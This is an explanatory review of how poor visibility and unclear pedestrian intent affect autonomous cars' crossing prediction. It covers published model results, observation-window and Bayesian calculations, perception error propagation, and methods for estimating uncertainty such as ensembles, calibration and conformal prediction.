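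The scores below are AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a model rates a random person who crossed as more likely to cross than a random person who didn't. Guessing and giving everyone the same answer both score 50%, so AUC is harder to inflate than accuracy.

| Model | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| I3D | 65% | 51% |
| SF-GRU | 62% | 53% |
| PCPA | 74% | 65% |

All three models did worse at night, by 9 to 14 percentage points. I3D, which uses only images, did little better than guessing. SF-GRU and PCPA, which also use the pedestrian's position and posture and the car's speed, lost less. Scores were only 1 to 3 points lower for people who were hidden for part of the clip. All three models are older than the models that score best in daylight, so newer ones may do better.

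Bokkasam and colleagues also tested four models that predict where a person will be 1.5 seconds later. At night, the error was 4% to 5% higher for the two models that use image data and about 9% lower for the two that rely on the box around the pedestrian. This suggests that the images became less useful at night, not that people moved less predictably. But the errors are in squared pixels, so they would also shrink if the people in the night-time clips were further away.

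People drew these boxes by hand, so every model received an accurate position even at night. A car has to rely on its own detector, which may miss pedestrians or misplace the box, so its predictions would probably lose more accuracy at night.

### Rain and fog

There is less evidence on rain and fog, and much of it comes from simulations. *Predicting Pedestrian Crossing Intentions in Adverse Weather With Self-Attention Models* (Elgazwy, Elgazzar and Khamis, 2025) describes software that detects and corrects image defects caused by bad weather, then passes the images to a network that predicts crossings. The paper reports leading results on the JAAD dataset and a short processing time.

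Few of JAAD's clips have bad weather, however, so a good overall score doesn't show that the repair step helps in rain or fog. Elgazwy (2023), in *Intention prediction of pedestrians in challenging weather conditions using deep learning*, reported 69% accuracy on JAAD-beh and 82% on JAAD-all for a similar system. Predicting the same outcome for every pedestrian scores about 63% and 82%, respectively. A more useful test would compare predictions on the same bad-weather clips with and without the repair.

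Another approach is to use an event camera, in which each pixel sends a signal only when its brightness changes. This lets the camera handle fast movement and large differences in brightness. *Pedestrian intention prediction in Adverse Weather Conditions with Spiking Neural Networks* (Sakhai, Mazurek and colleagues, 2024) compared simulated event cameras with ordinary ones in sunshine and in bad weather, including rain, storms and fog. It used three networks, including a "spiking" network, which passes signals as brief pulses. The table gives the AUC for predictions up to one second before a crossing.

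| Network | Event camera, bad weather | Ordinary camera, bad weather | Event camera, sunny | Ordinary camera, sunny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 80% | 65% | 95% | 72% |
| SlowFast | 58% | 83% | 94% | 82% |
| Spiking | 85% | 86% | 88% | 34% |

The event camera did better with all three networks in sunshine, but with only one in bad weather. The results are too erratic to show which camera is better. With ordinary images, the spiking network scored 86% in bad weather but only 34% in sunshine, which is worse than guessing. Sakhai and colleagues tested on 15% of their videos, only about 12 in bad weather and 18 in sunshine.

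They also used real bad-weather clips from JAAD, mainly to test whether networks could recognise a crossing already under way. On short clips, the two conventional networks scored about 75% in good weather but 44% and 36% in bad weather. The spiking network scored about 60% in both. Some of the errors came from questionable labels. In one clip, a man walking across the car's path was labelled as not crossing.

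A follow-up, *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Classification From Event-Based Vision Using Convolutional Spiking Neural Networks* (Teklu, Sakhai and colleagues, 2026), reports much higher scores for simulated event cameras. Accuracy fell only from 97.8% in normal weather to 94.8% in bad weather, but recall fell from 93% to 75%, so the share of missed crossings rose from 7% to 25%.

Even the 75% may overstate how well the network predicts crossing. Teklu and colleagues labelled a clip as "crossing" if any of its nine frames showed the person crossing, so the network sometimes only had to recognise a crossing already under way. The network also scored 96% on JAAD, but software generated that event data from ordinary video. The conversion can't recover light that the original camera missed, so this score doesn't show how a real event camera would perform in the dark.

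### Which cues disappear first

Small details usually disappear first. In the PIE dataset, most pedestrians are between 60 and 120 pixels tall, according to *Occlusion-Aware Diffusion Model for Pedestrian Intention Prediction* (2025). A head is about an eighth of a person's height, so it is roughly 8 to 15 pixels tall, and an eye is only one or two pixels wide. Noise or a slight blur can hide where someone is looking while their body is still easy to see.

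Posture should remain detectable a little longer, because arms and legs are several pixels wide. *Robust Low-Light Human Pose Estimation through Illumination-Texture Modulation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) identifies poor visibility and image noise as major obstacles to estimating posture in very dark images. Abbasi and colleagues found that their posture software sometimes mistook objects for people as distance increased, and failed completely when pedestrians were very far away.

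As visibility worsens, a pedestrian's walking direction should stay detectable longer than other cues, because the car can work it out from changes in position. At 1.5 metres per second, someone crossing the car's view moves 75 centimetres in half a second. For a typical pedestrian in the PIE dataset, that is a shift of about 25 to 55 pixels, much larger than their head.

This order follows from the size of each cue. To confirm it, researchers would need to darken or fog the same scenes step by step and measure when software can no longer detect each cue. Current models may still predict crossing fairly well without gaze and posture, since they rely heavily on position. But a person standing at the kerb isn't moving, so posture and head direction may be the only signs that they are about to step out.

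### Gaps in tracking

Poor visibility can also interrupt the record of a person's movement. In a sample of tracking data that Takken and You published, the software detected one pedestrian in only 10 of 17 consecutive frames. Those frames cover about half a second, which is as much history as many crossing predictors use. When the software detects someone again after a gap, it may treat them as a new person and discard the record of their earlier movements.

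*Occlusion-Aware Diffusion Model for Pedestrian Intention Prediction* measured the effect of such gaps by hiding one to five frames of a 15-frame history. The table shows accuracy on PIE when the hidden frames were scattered at random.

| Model | One frame hidden | Five frames hidden |
|---|---|---|
| PCPA (images, posture, position, speed) | 83% | 70% |
| TrEP (position, speed) | 89% | 85% |
| New model (position, speed, gaps filled in) | 91% | 90% |

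The new model fills each gap with random values and refines them step by step until they fit the frames it has. Without this gap-filling, its accuracy with five hidden frames dropped from 90% to 83%.

Inaccurate positions reduced accuracy more. With five frames still hidden, the researchers added random errors to the boxes around pedestrians. Accuracy fell from 90% to 79% when the errors had a standard deviation of 5, and to 71% when it was 10. So a detector that keeps finding a person in fog but places the box badly could still cause poor predictions.

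The random gaps were probably easier to fill than those on a dark or foggy road, where the missing frames are often the earliest ones because the pedestrian was further away. A model can estimate a pedestrian's position between two sightings fairly well, but it has much less information about where the person was before the first sighting.

*ObsBridge* (2026) tested a similar repair method on first-person recordings in which 85% of pedestrian histories were incomplete. Before the repair, the average error in predicted position was 0.57 metres for all pedestrians and 0.69 metres for those seen in only one to three of the eight frames. The repair reduced these errors to 0.54 and 0.64 metres, but pedestrians with short histories were still harder to predict.

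### Do pedestrians behave differently in rain and darkness?

Bad weather and darkness may also change how people cross. *WTTFNet*, which predicts where people will walk in an urban complex, uses weather and time of day as inputs for this reason, but walking between shops and escalators is different from crossing a road. None of the crossing studies above measured whether the same kinds of pedestrians walk faster or accept shorter gaps in traffic when it is wet, cold or dark.

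In the Indian results, the models that used only boxes did no worse at night, so people may move almost as predictably then as during the day. But those models predict movement over 1.5 seconds, and the results don't show whether people chose riskier moments to cross at night.

Even small changes in pedestrian behaviour would matter. Suppose a pedestrian 1.5 metres from the car's path hurries through the rain at 1.8 metres per second instead of 1.5. They would reach the path in 0.83 seconds instead of 1, and a car at 50 km/h would have 2.3 metres less road in which to react. If they also accepted a four-second gap in traffic instead of a five-second one, the car would be 14 metres closer when they set off. These numbers are illustrative, and the effect could be reversed if people slow down on slippery ground or wait for longer gaps.

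Waiting in cold rain might also make pedestrians impatient sooner, so that they accept shorter gaps in traffic. A model trained only on dry-weather data would have no examples of this and could underestimate the chance that they will cross.

Hoods and umbrellas hide the pedestrian's head from the car and can also block the pedestrian's view of traffic. Someone under a low umbrella may step out without looking, so a model that relies on a glance at traffic to predict crossing could miss it.

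Pedestrians may also overestimate how visible they are at night. They can see a car's headlights from far away, but a dark coat reflects little of that light back to the car's camera. Someone who wrongly assumes that the car has detected them will expect it to slow down, and may step out in front of it.

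## Do poor visibility and unclear intent make each other worse?

Poor visibility and unclear intent make each other worse only if together they do more harm than the sum of what each does alone. Rain makes pedestrians harder to detect, and a hesitating pedestrian's intent is hard to judge, so a car that faces both problems has a harder decision than a car that faces one. But the decision would also be harder if the two harms added up, or if they overlapped so that the second added little.

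### Less time to watch

The car can study the person at the kerb from the moment it reliably detects them until the last moment at which braking can still stop it in time. The length of this observation window is

W = (D − S)/v

where D is the reliable detection distance, S is the stopping distance and v is the car's speed.

Suppose an automated car travelling at 50 km/h detects pedestrians from 60 metres away on a dry road and needs 20.7 metres to stop. It has 2.8 seconds to watch a pedestrian before it must brake. If rain cuts the detection distance to 35 metres and increases the stopping distance to 28.4 metres, the car has only 0.5 seconds to watch, slightly less than the length of video that many crossing predictors need. The detection distance falls by 42%, but the time to watch falls by 83%.

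Both detection distances are assumptions, but the window always shrinks by a larger percentage than the detection distance does, because the stopping distance has to be subtracted first. Reducing the detection distance by 1% shrinks the window by 1.5% on the dry road and by more than 5% on the wet road.

Measured in seconds, though, the total loss is just the sum of the two losses. The shorter detection distance takes away 1.8 seconds and the longer stopping distance takes away just over half a second, and neither figure depends on the other.

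Rain also changes which part of the person's behaviour the car can observe before it has to brake. Suppose they step off the kerb one second before the car would reach them, which puts them in its path just as it arrives. The window for observing them runs from 3.3 to 0.5 seconds before the step on the dry road, but only from 1.5 to 1.0 seconds before it on the wet road. Rain removes the early part of the window because the car detects the person later, and the last half-second because the car has to brake sooner.

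The lost early seconds are usually less informative than the later ones. In *GLANCE-LT*, Vinkestijn and You (2026) studied how pedestrians in the PIE dataset behaved in the seconds before they crossed. Four seconds ahead, 38% of the people who later crossed were moving towards the road, compared with 30% of those who didn't cross. That gap widened only in the last two seconds. An earlier model they cite had an F1 score of 0.84 when predicting one second ahead but 0.61 at four seconds. The half-second lost at the end may therefore matter more than a half-second lost earlier.

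### Weaker evidence

Poor visibility also makes each cue less reliable. Suppose the car starts with a 0.3 probability that the person will cross, and then the person turns their head and leans forward. The strength of this cue is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the cue is among people who cross than among people who don't. The car updates its estimate with Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

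A probability of 0.3 gives odds of 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. A clear cue with a ratio of 8 raises the odds to 3.4, or a probability of 0.77, while a blurred cue with a ratio of 2 raises them to 0.86, or a probability of only 0.46.

A cue doesn't need much blurring to lose that much strength. Suppose 80% of people who cross show it and 10% of the others do, which gives the ratio of 8. If the software misreads the cue a fraction e of the time, in either direction, the ratio becomes

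(0.8(1 − e) + 0.2e) / (0.1(1 − e) + 0.9e)

Misreading 10% of cases lowers the ratio to about 4, and misreading 27% lowers it to 2. The ratio falls quickly because most people in this example don't show the cue, so even a small error rate creates many false sightings.

Cues to whether a pedestrian will cross are often weak, even in good light. Vinkestijn and You found that four seconds before the event, 73% of people who crossed had their heads turned towards the road, but so did 37% of people who didn't cross. A turned head was therefore about twice as common among those who crossed.

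The next table combines poor visibility with unclear intent. It shows the estimated probability that the pedestrian will cross after the car has registered the cue, starting from 0.3 each time. The telling cue has a ratio of 8, and the weak cue uses the head-turning figures.

| | Clear view | Blurred view (27% misread) |
|---|---|---|
| Telling cue | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Weak cue | 0.46 | 0.37 |

Blur lowers the estimate by 0.31 when the cue is strong but by only 0.09 when it is weak. If the two losses added up, the estimate for a weak, blurred cue would be 0.15, which is impossible here because a cue that favours crossing can't push the estimate below 0.3. So for a single cue, the effects of poor visibility and unclear intent overlap instead of amplifying each other, because a weak cue contains little information for blur to hide.

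### Where the two do amplify each other

The result changes when the car can look more than once, because each new look multiplies the odds again if the person keeps showing the cue. Given more time, a weak cue can therefore become as convincing as a strong one.

Suppose the car must be at least 90% sure that the person will cross, and each look takes half a second. The evidence must then multiply the starting odds by at least 21. A cue with a ratio of 8 does this in two looks, or 1 second, while a cue with a ratio of 2 takes five looks, or 2.5 seconds. The table compares these times with the observation window, using the same detection distances as before.

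| Road and speed | Window | Telling cue (needs 1 s) | Weak cue (needs 2.5 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, 50 km/h | 2.8 s | In time | In time |
| Wet, 50 km/h | 0.5 s | Too late | Too late |
| Dry, 40 km/h | 4.1 s | In time | In time |
| Wet, 40 km/h | 1.4 s | In time | Too late |
| Wet, 30 km/h | 2.8 s | In time | In time |

"Too late" means that the car must choose before it is sure, not that it will hit anyone.

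At 40 km/h, the car can handle either rain or a pedestrian whose intent is unclear, but not both at once, so each problem makes the other worse. At 50 km/h in rain, the car has too little time even when the pedestrian's intent is clear, so unclear intent can't make the outcome worse. At 30 km/h, it has enough time to handle both.

The calculation underestimates how long the car needs because it treats every observation as new evidence. When a pedestrian's head stays turned for two seconds, repeated observations add little new evidence, and fog that causes one misreading will probably cause the next. The table also assumes that rain doesn't blur the cues. Under more realistic assumptions, the car would need more time, and amplification would still occur, but at a lower speed.

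### How errors pass down the chain

Besides missing a person entirely, a car's perception system sometimes puts them in the wrong place, loses them for a moment or mistakes them for something else. *PEM* (Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues, 2023) describes these faults with a perception error model. The model takes the true list of objects around the car, W, and adds an error, E. The planner then responds to W + E, the list that the car perceives. Engineers can therefore test a planner against realistic mistakes without simulating every raindrop and laser pulse.

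Missed detections disrupt prediction more when they come in runs than when they are scattered. Suppose a detector checks for a pedestrian ten times a second and finds them 80% of the time. If every check is independent, the chance that a given half-second contains no detection is 0.03%. If the overall detection rate is still 80% but each miss has a 90% chance of being followed by another, that chance rises to 13%. Piazzoni and colleagues therefore use a Markov chain, in which the chance of detecting someone depends on whether the system detected them a moment earlier. After a half-second with no detections, a predictor has none of the history it normally uses.

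Small errors in measured position become large errors in estimated speed. If each position has a typical error of 0.3 metres, a speed calculated from two positions half a second apart has a typical error of 0.85 metres per second, more than half of walking pace. Over two seconds, that speed error shifts the person's predicted position by 1.7 metres. A person standing 1.5 metres from the car's path could appear to be walking into it, or someone walking towards it could appear to be standing still. Tracking software reduces the error by averaging over more frames, but that takes time.

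Crossing predictions can jump when the software changes how it labels an object. Suppose it gives a 60% chance that a dim shape is a pedestrian and a 40% chance that it is a lamp post. If it passes on only the likelier label, the predictor treats the shape as a pedestrian and might estimate a 0.3 chance of crossing. If the label flips in the next frame, the estimate drops to zero. Passing on both possibilities gives a steadier estimate of 0.6 × 0.3, or 0.18. Detecting an object is also a separate step from recognising the danger. Vinkestijn and You note that in the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, the test car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but recognised the coming collision only 1.2 seconds before.

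Piazzoni and colleagues fitted their model to the errors that Apollo, an open-source driving system, made on real recordings from Boston and Singapore. They then simulated a pedestrian stepping in front of the car 500 times for each set of sensors. With errors typical of a single front camera, the car came within a metre of the pedestrian in 99.2% of runs. With lidar, or with all the sensors together, it never did. The camera system detected the pedestrian about as often as the others, but placed them so inaccurately that the planner didn't identify the coming collision. This shows that a system with a good detection rate can still make dangerous errors, but it is weak evidence about cameras in general because it comes from one camera with one version of Apollo's software.

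Noisy measurements and missed detections can also make each other worse. In *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier designs usually handled one or the other, and rarely their combined effect. For a car following another vehicle, they derive an upper limit on the average squared error in the car's behaviour. The limit rises with noise and falls when the car corrects its errors faster. Missed detections can slow that correction, so the same amount of noise can do more harm. But this is a worst-case limit, and it covers only sensor errors, not the uncertainty of a pedestrian who hasn't decided what to do.

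An early field test shows how hard it is to trace errors through a complete system. Morales Alvarez, Moreno and colleagues (2020), in *Autonomous Driving*, ran a crossing predictor on recordings from an automated car that drove around a Spanish university campus at no more than 20 km/h. The system detected 93% of pedestrians, tracked 87% of those it detected and predicted crossing with 75% accuracy. Multiplying the three figures gives 61%, but this is correct only if the 75% excludes pedestrians the system failed to detect or track. It may include them, because the published counts add up to all 392 pedestrians in the recordings.

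Morales Alvarez and colleagues blame the wrong predictions on errors that built up from stage to stage. They mention that low sun spoiled the posture estimates and that the car's turns distorted pedestrians' apparent paths, but they didn't measure how much each contributed. The predictor had also been trained on PIE's Toronto street scenes and then used, without retraining, in a space shared by cars and pedestrians. That change of setting could explain some of the errors even if the sensing worked properly.

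### Does it help to pass the doubt along?

If errors build up because each stage passes on its results without their uncertainty, including that uncertainty should help. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) tests this with two predictors that share a basic design. Trajectron++ receives each road user's position and movement. HAICU also receives the probabilities that the road user is a car, a pedestrian or something else.

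Both predictors fed the same planner. For each future moment, the planner draws an ellipse around a road user's predicted position, large enough to contain them with a chosen probability. It then plans a path that keeps the car outside that ellipse, allowing for the size of both vehicles. A less certain prediction produces a larger ellipse and leaves the car less room.

Shah and colleagues ran closed-loop tests on nuPlan, a planning benchmark in which simulated road users react to the car. They included a simple baseline that assumes everyone keeps their current speed and direction. Higher values are better in every row.

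| | Trajectron++ | HAICU | Constant velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score, planning 3 s ahead | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Overall score, planning 8 s ahead | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Progress along the route, 8 s | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Time to collision, 8 s | 1.2 s | 2.5 s | 1.7 s |

HAICU's lead over Trajectron++ is large compared with the statistical error of about 0.05 on each score at eight seconds, but not at three. Its lead over the constant-velocity baseline is not large compared with that error at either three or eight seconds.

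A bigger problem with interpreting the result is that nuPlan doesn't supply class probabilities, so HAICU ran without the information that sets it apart. It had been trained on a different dataset that included them, which may have taught it to judge better how widely to spread its predictions. On nuPlan, its predicted positions were less accurate than those of Trajectron++, but it gave a higher probability to what happened. The comparison therefore supports using predictors that describe their uncertainty well, but it doesn't show that a car drives better when its perception system reports, at that moment, that a shape in the fog might be a person.

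A second test by Shah and colleagues is more relevant to whether poor visibility and unclear intent amplify each other. They multiplied the covariance of each prediction, a measure of its spread, by factors from 0.25 to 5 before passing it to the planner. A factor of 5 makes the prediction ellipses a little more than twice as wide, which is roughly what less precise sensing might do. HAICU's score fell from 0.73 to 0.64, and Trajectron++'s fell from 0.56 to 0.47.

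The weaker and stronger predictors both lost 0.09, so it looks as if the harm from the extra uncertainty simply adds to the harm from weaker prediction. At a factor of 4, the losses were 0.07 and 0.13, which looks more like the two problems amplifying each other. The statistical errors are too large to tell which pattern is real. The planner also treats other road users as vehicles, and the scores don't separate out encounters with pedestrians.

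### Multiplying, adding and slowing down

The effects multiply most clearly in collision risk. In *MTBF Model for AVs*, Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) estimate how often a car will crash by multiplying its rate of perception errors by the probability that it is in a situation where such an error would cause a collision. Failing to detect a pedestrian does no harm if they stay on the pavement, but may kill them if they step into the road.

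Suppose 1 in 1,000 people near a road steps out dangerously, and a car fails to detect 1% of the people there. If the two are independent, the car fails to detect a dangerous pedestrian once in every 100,000 encounters. Fog that makes detection failures five times as common raises this to 5 in 100,000. Outside a school where people are three times as likely to step out dangerously, the rate is 3 in 100,000 in clear weather and 15 in fog. Fog therefore adds 12 failures per 100,000 encounters outside the school, compared with 4 on the ordinary street.

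Whether poor visibility and unclear intent amplify each other depends on whether risk is measured in relative or absolute terms. Fog multiplies the risk by five on both streets, so its relative effect is the same on each. But the number of people injured depends on absolute risk, and the two problems together add much more of that than the sum of what each adds alone.

Weather also makes the assumption of independence doubtful. Suppose it rains 10% of the time, and rain raises the miss rate from 1% to 5% and dangerous crossings from 1 to 3 in 1,000. Multiplying the overall averages gives 1.7 failures per 100,000 encounters. Calculating wet and dry weather separately and adding the results, weighted by how often each occurs, gives 2.4, about 40% more, because misses and dangerous crossings are both more common in rain. Oboril and colleagues' full model allows separate calculations for different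 driving conditions, but their worked example was motorway driving without pedestrians. Studies of crossing in bad weather don't yet show whether rain makes people cross more dangerously.

Errors in a pedestrian's predicted position compound less severely, because the squares of the errors add up if the errors are independent. Suppose the person's own unpredictability gives a typical error of 1.5 metres two seconds ahead, and noisy sensing gives the 1.7 metres calculated earlier. The combined error is about 2.3 metres, less than the sum of 3.2 metres. Sensor noise therefore widens the range of possible positions less for an unpredictable pedestrian than for a predictable one. This is the same kind of overlap as with a single blurred cue.

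Whether poor visibility and unclear intent make each other worse depends on what is measured. The seconds each takes from the car's time to respond add up, the position errors they cause partly overlap, and their effects on how many dangerous pedestrians the car misses multiply. They amplify each other most near a deadline, when the car has just enough time to cope with one of them.

Slowing down can compensate for both problems because it postpones that deadline. In the wet example, reducing speed from 50 to 30 km/h lengthens the window from 0.5 to 2.8 seconds, the same as on the dry road at 50 km/h. The sensors are no better and the person's intent is no clearer, but the car has time to observe the person more. This works only while the detection distance is longer than the stopping distance. If fog limits detection to 10 metres, even a car travelling at 30 km/h on a wet road has no window.

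Simulations by Piazzoni and colleagues give some support for this. When they added a slower vehicle ahead of the car in the jaywalking scenario, the camera-only car came within a metre of an obstacle in 59% of runs, down from 99.2% without that vehicle. They attribute the improvement to slower driving. Better sensing can't explain it because the perception model was the same. But the camera-only car came within a metre of the vehicle in 61.6% of runs with no pedestrian, so many of the remaining near-collisions may have involved the vehicle.

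### Has anyone tested both together?

No published experiment appears to have varied both how well a car can see a pedestrian and how clear the pedestrian's intentions are, then measured whether the combined effect is worse than the two separate effects added together. The closest work is a doctoral thesis from the University of Waterloo in Canada, *Dependable Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles Considering Perception Uncertainties* (Zhang, 2024). Zhang worked with WATonoBus, an automated shuttle that drives around the campus at less than 30 km/h in sun, rain, fog and snow, with a human operator on board.

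The shuttle measures its own perception errors using fixed objects, such as stop signs and light poles, whose exact positions are on its map. Each time it detects one, it compares the detected position with the mapped one, and it uses the differences to estimate how far off its detections of nearby pedestrians might be. As conditions change, the system refits this estimate with new data. In one example, when the weather changed from sunshine to snow, the best mix used 60% of the new measurements and 20% of the old ones.

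The method assumes that errors for poles and signs resemble errors for people, which may not be true in the worst conditions. In the fog-chamber tests described earlier, lidar could still detect traffic signs in fog that hid the dark lower half of a pedestrian dummy. A car that measures its errors on reflective signs could therefore underestimate its errors for someone in a dark coat.

Zhang's system then traces how this position uncertainty affects later stages, including the estimated time to collision. It uses the result to decide whether to stop or go, and whether to lower the top speed or leave more space around obstacles.

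Zhang designed 198 simulated cases to test these decisions. They cover nine kinds of pedestrian behaviour, including a person who starts to cross and turns back, one who walks along the pavement and suddenly crosses, and a group in which one member behaves unexpectedly. The position errors had standard deviations of 1.5, 2 or 2.5 metres. An error of 2.5 metres equals 0.3 seconds of travel at 30 km/h. That is a lot for this shuttle, because its existing software generally needed about one second's warning to avoid a collision in an earlier test.

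This design varies perception errors and pedestrian behaviour together, so it could be used to test whether large errors do more harm when the pedestrian is unpredictable. Zhang instead used it to compare the new decision method with a baseline. All the simulations were set in sunny daylight, with the errors added artificially. A separate test used recorded real-world data with changing weather. Zhang reports that the new method improved safety in both tests. *An Uncertainty-Aware, Dual-Tiered Decision-Making Method for Safe Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) likewise reports fewer violations of the requirement to stop safely and longer minimum times to collision. These results suggest that a planner benefits from taking into account how unreliable its perception is, whether or not the two problems amplify each other.

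Other studies vary only one of the two factors. Teklu and colleagues compared the same crossing task in normal and bad simulated weather, but they didn't sort the pedestrians by how clear their intentions were. Takken and You describe a night-time clip of several people standing close together in poor light, where Gemini wrongly predicted that one of them would cross. They think that the grouping and the darkness both made the clip difficult. Without a daylight version of the same scene, nobody can tell whether either alone would have been enough to cause the error.

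*Occlusion-induced risk and interventions in pedestrian-autonomous truck interactions on multi-lane roads* (2026), a virtual-reality study, does vary weather and intent together, but from the pedestrian's point of view. Participants encountered an approaching vehicle that either yielded or kept going, in sunshine or rain. Rain lengthened the simulated braking distance from 11.2 to 12.4 metres for a car and from 18.0 to 22.1 metres for a truck. The vehicle displayed a message indicating whether it would yield, so its intention was always clear, and the pedestrian, not the vehicle, had to judge what the other would do.

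## Can the car tell how uncertain it is?

A car can slow down for fog only if it can tell that its view has worsened. The detector's confidence scores aren't enough, because they can stay high for images unlike any in its training data. Engineers therefore need other ways to estimate how much to trust an output, and a separate check on the sensors.

### Comparing several networks

An ensemble is a group of networks that do the same task. How much their predictions differ helps separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose five networks all predict a 0.5 chance of crossing for someone who leans forward at the kerb and then hesitates. The predictions match, so the uncertainty is aleatoric. For someone under a large umbrella in snow, the five predictions might be 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The average is still 0.5, but the spread suggests a gap in what the networks have learned.

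If pᵢ is each network's estimate and p is their average, then

p(1 − p) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of pᵢ

The left side is the total uncertainty, 0.25 for both people. The first term on the right is the aleatoric part and the second is the epistemic part. The hesitating person's 0.25 is all aleatoric. For the person under the umbrella, 0.15 is aleatoric and 0.10 is epistemic.

*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), a study done at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, applied this idea to stop signs. The researchers ran five detectors on mostly simulated scenes and calculated the average and standard deviation of the five confidence scores. For a safe stop, the average had to pass a threshold while the car was still farther from the sign than its stopping distance. Fog and low sun worsened detection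 most, and the effect grew with distance. Performance also dropped when bad weather coincided with other problems, such as an object covering part of the sign.

The method does not work when all the networks fail together. Suppose moderate fog produces scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.3, 0 and 0, with a standard deviation of 0.32. In thicker fog, all five scores fall to zero, and so does the standard deviation, just as on an empty road. Shared failures are likely if the networks have the same gaps, and all five detectors were trained on the same collection of everyday photographs. Vassilev and colleagues describe the spread as a heuristic substitute for the true uncertainty. Running five networks also takes roughly five times as much computing as running one.

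### Counting evidence

An evidential network needs only one run. It outputs an amount of evidence for each answer, here a for crossing and b for not crossing. The usual formulas are

probability of crossing = (a + 1)/(a + b + 2)

uncertainty = 2/(a + b + 2)

With 50 units of evidence on each side, the probability is 0.5 and the uncertainty is 0.02. With no evidence, the probability is still 0.5, but the uncertainty is 1. A planner can therefore distinguish a case where the evidence is evenly split from one where there is no evidence. TrEP, one of the crossing predictors that researchers tested with hidden video frames, works this way.

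The weakness is that the same network produces both the prediction and the evidence. If it was trained only on clear images, the evidence may not fall when the image is foggy.

### Distance from the training data

Another approach is to measure how unusual a case is. Inside a network, each case becomes a list of numbers called features. The Mahalanobis distance D compares a new case's features x with the training average m:

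D² = (x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m)

S is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which ones tend to vary together. With a single feature, D is the number of standard deviations from the average. If the average is 10 and the standard deviation is 2, a value of 16 gives D = 3 and D² = 9. With several features, an unusual combination of values can give a large D even when each value is ordinary by itself.

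In *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion*, Ashayer, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used this distance to flag predictions likely to be wrong. They tested their model on two versions of the Pedestrian Situated Intent (PSI) dataset, one with 110 videos and one with 204. They then removed the least familiar cases and measured accuracy on the rest.

| Dataset | All cases | Most familiar 90% | Most familiar 80% |
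|---|---|---|---|
| PSI 1.0 | 88.8% | 91.4% | 93.5% |
| PSI 2.0 | 70.8% | 73.1% | 75.2% |

Removing a fifth of the cases raised accuracy by 4.7 and 4.4 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives the gain as at most 0.4 points, which is probably a mistake.

Out of 1,000 cases in PSI 2.0, the model would get 292 wrong. The 200 cases it flagged as least familiar would contain about 94 of those errors, so it would be right on only slightly more than half of the flagged cases. But the other 198 or so errors would be among the 800 cases that looked more familiar. On PSI 1.0, the flagged fifth contained just over half of all the errors.

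The distance can stay almost the same even when the model has much less information. It was 26.5 for a pedestrian walking over a marked crossing in plain view and 26.8 for one whose lower body was hidden behind parked cars. It did rise to 119 for someone who had paused near parked cars. It reached 2,330 in a crowded scene with no written description, but the missing description may have contributed to that.

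The test shows only a limited amount about a real car because many of the model's inputs, including hesitation and gaze, come from explanations that people wrote after watching the videos. A car wouldn't have these explanations, and they may partly reveal the answer. Ashayer and colleagues also didn't compare results by weather. The model receives prepared features instead of images, so a wet lens would affect its distance score only if it changed those features.

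### Does 90% confidence mean right 90% of the time?

A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. To measure this, engineers group predictions by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy.

| Stated confidence | Predictions | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 24 (60%) | 0 |
| 80% | 40 | 28 (70%) | 0.10 |
| 95% | 20 | 16 (80%) | 0.15 |

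The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each group. Here it is 0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.07.

A low calibration error can hide serious overconfidence in rare conditions. If 2% of the predictions come from fog and their confidence is 0.40 too high, they add at most 0.008 to the overall error. A predictor can also be well calibrated without being useful. In the usual test on the PIE dataset, about 28% of pedestrians cross, so a program that gave everyone that same probability would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't distinguish pedestrians who cross from those who don't.

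A common fix is temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw output by a constant before converting it to a probability. Dividing by 2 turns a confidence of 0.95 into 0.81. Engineers choose the constant using recordings that the network wasn't trained on. If those recordings show clear weather, the constant may be wrong in fog, where the network could be overconfident by a different amount.

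The reported calibration error also depends on how it is defined. Ashayer and colleagues found that temperature scaling lowered the error from 0.31 to 0.19 on PSI 2.0 but left it at about 0.36 on PSI 1.0. When they used the model's confidence in whichever answer it chose, the errors were only 0.04 and 0.05.

The 0.36 is too high to be an ordinary calibration error, which can't exceed the square root of the Brier score. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, was 0.093 on PSI 1.0, so the limit is about 0.30. The calculation may have compared the probability of crossing with the share of correct answers, which would count a confident, correct prediction of "not crossing" as a large error.

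### A guarantee that fog can break

Conformal prediction gives a range instead of a single answer and guarantees that the range will contain the truth with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

Suppose engineers have software that predicts where a pedestrian will be in two seconds. They run it on 99 recordings that they didn't use for training, measure the error in each, and sort the errors by size. The 90th smallest is 1.2 metres, so the car draws a circle of radius 1.2 metres around every new prediction. If the new case comes from the same conditions as the recordings, its error is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 100 errors, so it has a 90% chance of being at most 1.2 metres.

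This works even with a poor predictor, which simply gets larger circles. But it depends on the new case resembling the recordings. Suppose all 99 show clear weather and fog doubles the typical error. The circles stay the same size. If the errors follow a bell curve in each direction, with standard deviation s, the share of people inside a circle of radius r is

1 − exp(−r²/(2s²))

For 90% coverage in clear weather, r²/(2s²) must be 2.30. Doubling s divides this by four, to 0.58, and coverage falls to 44%. The car would still use the 90% figure, although more than half the pedestrians would end up outside their circles.

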